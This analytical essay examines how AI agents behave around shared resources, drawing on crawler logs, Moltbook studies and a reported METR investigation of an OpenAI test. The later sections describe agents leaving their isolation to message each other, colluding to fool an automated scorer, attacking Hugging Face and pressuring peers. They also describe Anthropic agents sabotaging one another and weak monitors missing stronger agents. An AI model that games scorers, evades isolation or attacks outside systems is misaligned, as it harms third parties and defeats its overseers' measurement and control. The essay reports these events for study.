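No one assigns agents on the open internet to groups of set sizes, such as 4 and 64. Outsiders know about these agents mostly from website operators' logs, studies of one social network, and one incident that OpenAI let outside researchers examine.

### Crawlers on code-hosting sites

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, in these cases mostly to collect training data for AI models. It may follow links without using a language model to make decisions, so the company that runs it decides whether to limit how much it downloads.

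*Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) describes how crawlers disrupted SourceHut, the small code-hosting service DeVault founded. The crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file that lists the pages they should leave alone on a site. DeVault spent 20 to 100 percent of his time each week fending them off. The service still had dozens of brief outages a week, and important work ran weeks or months late.

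Ryabitsev (2026) reports in *Creepy crawlies* that git.kernel.org, which hosts the code of the Linux operating system, receives about 6 million requests a day for individual commits, the recorded changes to the code. He estimates, on generous assumptions, that only 2 percent of the site's traffic is legitimate. Crawlers keep 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores busy around the clock, more than all legitimate use combined. The site usually stays fast, though, and when it goes down, the cause is more often a badly designed system for testing code than crawlers.

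Both accounts come from people dealing with the worst offenders. A crawler that obeys robots.txt and spaces out its requests goes unnoticed, so we can't determine from these logs what share of operators limit their crawling this way. The unwanted traffic could come from a handful of companies or from hundreds.

It isn't clear that the companies running crawlers face a social dilemma among themselves, even though server capacity is a common-pool resource and each company keeps all the data its crawler collects while bearing almost none of the burden. Fishers who overfish lose their own future catch, but a crawler's operator loses little when a site goes down, because it can move to another site and return later, as Ryabitsev says the crawlers do. Most of the harm falls on the host and the site's users.

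Some of the overuse does not seem to benefit the companies. Anyone can copy the whole history of Linux with a single command. The crawlers instead request each of its 1.48 million commits as a separate web page, and do the same for 922 near-identical copies of the project, for a total of about 1.4 billion pages. Theories of free riding assume that restraint means giving up some benefit, but here it would probably save work. Perhaps a crawler that treats every site alike is cheaper to build than one adapted to each site.

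### What the hosts tried

Ryabitsev's team first blocked crawlers that identified themselves, then individual internet addresses, then whole networks. Blocking stopped working when requests came from millions of home and mobile connections, each of which sent four or five requests and then no more. The team had a record of every request but could not tell which ones came from the same company.

It then used a tool called Anubis to make each visitor's browser solve a puzzle. The browser had to find a string that, combined with the visitor's address, produced a code starting with four zeros. Each additional zero makes the puzzle about 16 times harder. Four zeros kept the crawlers away for a few months, and five zeros for a few more. Now a third of the 6 million daily requests get through. If 2 percent of all requests are legitimate and all of those get through, crawlers still send about 94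 percent of the requests that do.

Because the puzzle includes the visitor's address, a crawler that keeps changing addresses probably has to keep solving new puzzles. Each new identity therefore takes computing time, which should help against pseudonyms that are easy to replace. But honest visitors have to solve the puzzle too. A puzzle that requires five zeros takes a phone a few seconds and makes the phone uncomfortably warm, while some companies evidently think the data is worth the computing time. The host also earns nothing from the puzzle, whereas a fee would help to pay for servers. SourceHut had already started charging for one of its services after people used it to mine cryptocurrency.

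The administrators of git.kernel.org are now switching off features that generate large numbers of pages, and they expect to restrict others for anonymous visitors. Legitimate users will lose those features too.

A large host can add capacity instead. GitHub's monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, and it needed 4 million more processor cores to handle the AI-generated code (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*). It still had an outage in August 2026, after commits had doubled in four months (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). Somebody presumably wanted to store most of those commits, so the outage is better evidence of scarce capacity than of users failing to hold back.

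### Accounts and people on Moltbook

Moltbook is an online forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, while *MoltNet* (2026) tracks the activity of 148,000 over the first month. Both figures count accounts, so they don't show how many people set them up.

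Counting accounts instead of owners can lead to wrong conclusions about cooperation. Suppose one person owns 600 of the 1,000 accounts that share a public good, and 400 other people own one each. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the large owner gains by contributing even if nobody else does, like the firm with 40 of the 64 agents. An observer who sees 600 accounts contribute might conclude that large groups cooperate well, although only one of the 401 owners is contributing.

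More than one party may post from a single account. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report on a Moltbook database that exposed millions of access keys. An outsider with one of these keys could probably have posted as someone else's agent.

Agents on Moltbook seldom reciprocated interactions. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found less mutual interaction than in human networks, although the agents did form distinct communities. Low reciprocity is partly what we would expect in a large population. If each agent replies to ten others at random, the chance that any one of those ten also replies to it is about 10 percent among 100 agents and 0.01 percent among 100,000. But human social networks are large too, so size alone can't explain why the agents reciprocated less than people do.

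*MoltNet* also found little back-and-forth conversation, but the agents it studied responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. This is the closest thing to self-government in the Moltbook studies. However, agents might behave alike without influencing each other if they share a model or if their owners copied one another's instructions. *Structural Divergence* cautions that people design and configure the agents, and it treats Moltbook as a mixed system of humans and AI.

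Votes are just as hard to interpret. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of upvotes. Thousands of independent readers might have agreed on which posts were worth reading, or a few owners might have voted with many accounts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) looks for signs of coordination between accounts, but only ownership records could show which explanation is correct.

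These observations are weak evidence about how agents behave in social dilemmas. Commenting takes an agent almost no effort, and not replying leaves nobody worse off, so low reciprocity on a forum does not mean the same agents would overuse a shared service.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The clearest observed cases of agents making sacrifices for a group come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For the investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining events from July.

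OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They began searching together for a way to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to look for clues.

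Parts of this search required experiments that could ruin the task of the agent running them. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. It appears to have given in after another agent argued that the result would help hundreds. Another volunteer never reported back, and its transcript ends right after its experiment. But some agents put their own tasks first. The agent that proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high for what the others would learn.

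The volunteers often had little to lose. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves, and one reasoned that its own chances were close to zero. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The potential benefit was large because any number of agents could use the same result. If a volunteer gives up a 1 percent chance of success to run an experiment that raises the chances of 700 others by 0.1 percentage points each, the group loses 0.01 expected successes and gains 0.7. A purely selfish agent would still refuse, but one that cared even slightly about the others would agree. Similarly, in the public goods game with a fixed MPCR, each new member makes a contribution more valuable to the group.

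METR did not notice any free riding, such as agents working only on their own tasks while urging others to do research that would help everyone. Explicit trades of favours were rare. However, what helped the group mostly helped the individual agent too. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an automated analysis classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help others or return a favour. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

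### One principal and mostly one model

All of these agents worked for OpenAI. About 95 percent ran on the same internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had separate tasks but no separate users with conflicting interests, so the incident is poor evidence of how 1,200 agents working for 1,200 different people would behave.

The agents' cooperation did not serve their principal, OpenAI, either. OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, and by working together, they undermined that measurement and harmed another company. If we counted only how much agents helped each other, we would score the incident as a success.

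It is unclear why the agents made these sacrifices. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they gave in to pressure, they may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups for shared success. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. This fits the third hypothesis, and such learning could also have led the agents to treat requests from other agents as instructions.

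Running on the same model might have helped the agents cooperate. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models and found that two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration for their own model family than for others. The paper tested neither of the models in the incident and says it is unclear whether such consideration drove the cooperation there.

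The agents' instructions probably mattered more. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions for the same software project. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had much the same goal, and one agent's success did not prevent another's.

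OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The agents customers use may therefore behave quite differently.

### Tying an agent to its principal

A website can identify a visitor by internet address and by the name the visitor's software gives. But the software can give any name, and the address may belong to a household whose television relays other people's traffic. DeVault (2025) proposed terms of use that would require crawlers to name their operators, provide contact details, obey robots.txt and request data slowly enough not to affect other users. Such terms give a website grounds to act against a company that breaks them, but do not help it identify the company.

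Accounts work better, but an account identifies a principal only if the service checks who opened it. Even then, someone else can use the account if its key is exposed, as keys were on Moltbook.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some of OpenAI's agents began signing their messages, without being told to, so that others could check them against a published key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not whom that agent works for. To establish that, somebody the service trusts would have to vouch for the connection between the key and the principal.

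### What monitoring costs

Complete logs help to monitor a group only if someone examines them in time. OpenAI was the principal of all these agents and had records of most of what they did, but it found evidence linking them to the attack only on 20 July. The main message board had been active since 8 July, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits to study roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. AI models did most of the reading, and METR found them often unreliable. At the same price, reviewing 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Routine monitoring should cost far less, because METR searched the same transcripts repeatedly to work out who had influenced whom. But the savings may be limited, because a cheap monitor may miss what a stronger agent is doing. In tests described in METR's *Progress Report*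 (2026), detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was compared with the agent.

For a small host, the main burden may be staff time. DeVault had to review SourceHut's defences several times a day, and the defences still sometimes misclassified users as crawlers.

### The missing comparison

None of these cases shows whether cooperation rises or falls as the number of agents grows. If a site's problems get worse as more crawlers visit it, the cause may be the larger number of crawlers, or it may be that the new ones belong to less careful companies. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare similar populations of different sizes.

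The group using the message board had about 50 agents within a few hours and later grew to several hundred. As it grew, the main list of messages became unwieldy, so agents set up personal mailboxes. Some agents ignored requests to wait, and one invited objections to a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. Willingness to join in did not visibly decline, since over 90 percent of the 533 agents active around the start of the Hugging Face attack took part. But the agents were also learning from one another and changing projects during those days, so we cannot attribute any of this to numbers alone.

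METR's transcripts also cover only agents that used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 users were at most 6 percent. The rest may never have found the board. But if some saw it and didn't use it, the agents as a whole would seem less eager to cooperate than the transcripts suggest.

Operators hold most of the data needed for a comparison. A hosting service could publish its capacity each month, along with the number of principals it has verified, how many agents each one runs and how many exceed their limits. AI companies would have to disclose which crawlers are theirs and how many requests they send to each site, because the hosts cannot work this out. For each account, Moltbook could release the underlying model and a random code in place of the owner's name. OpenAI could report how many agents saw the message board without joining. It could also rerun harmless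 tasks in a sealed environment with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents per board, keeping the model, instructions and budgets the same.
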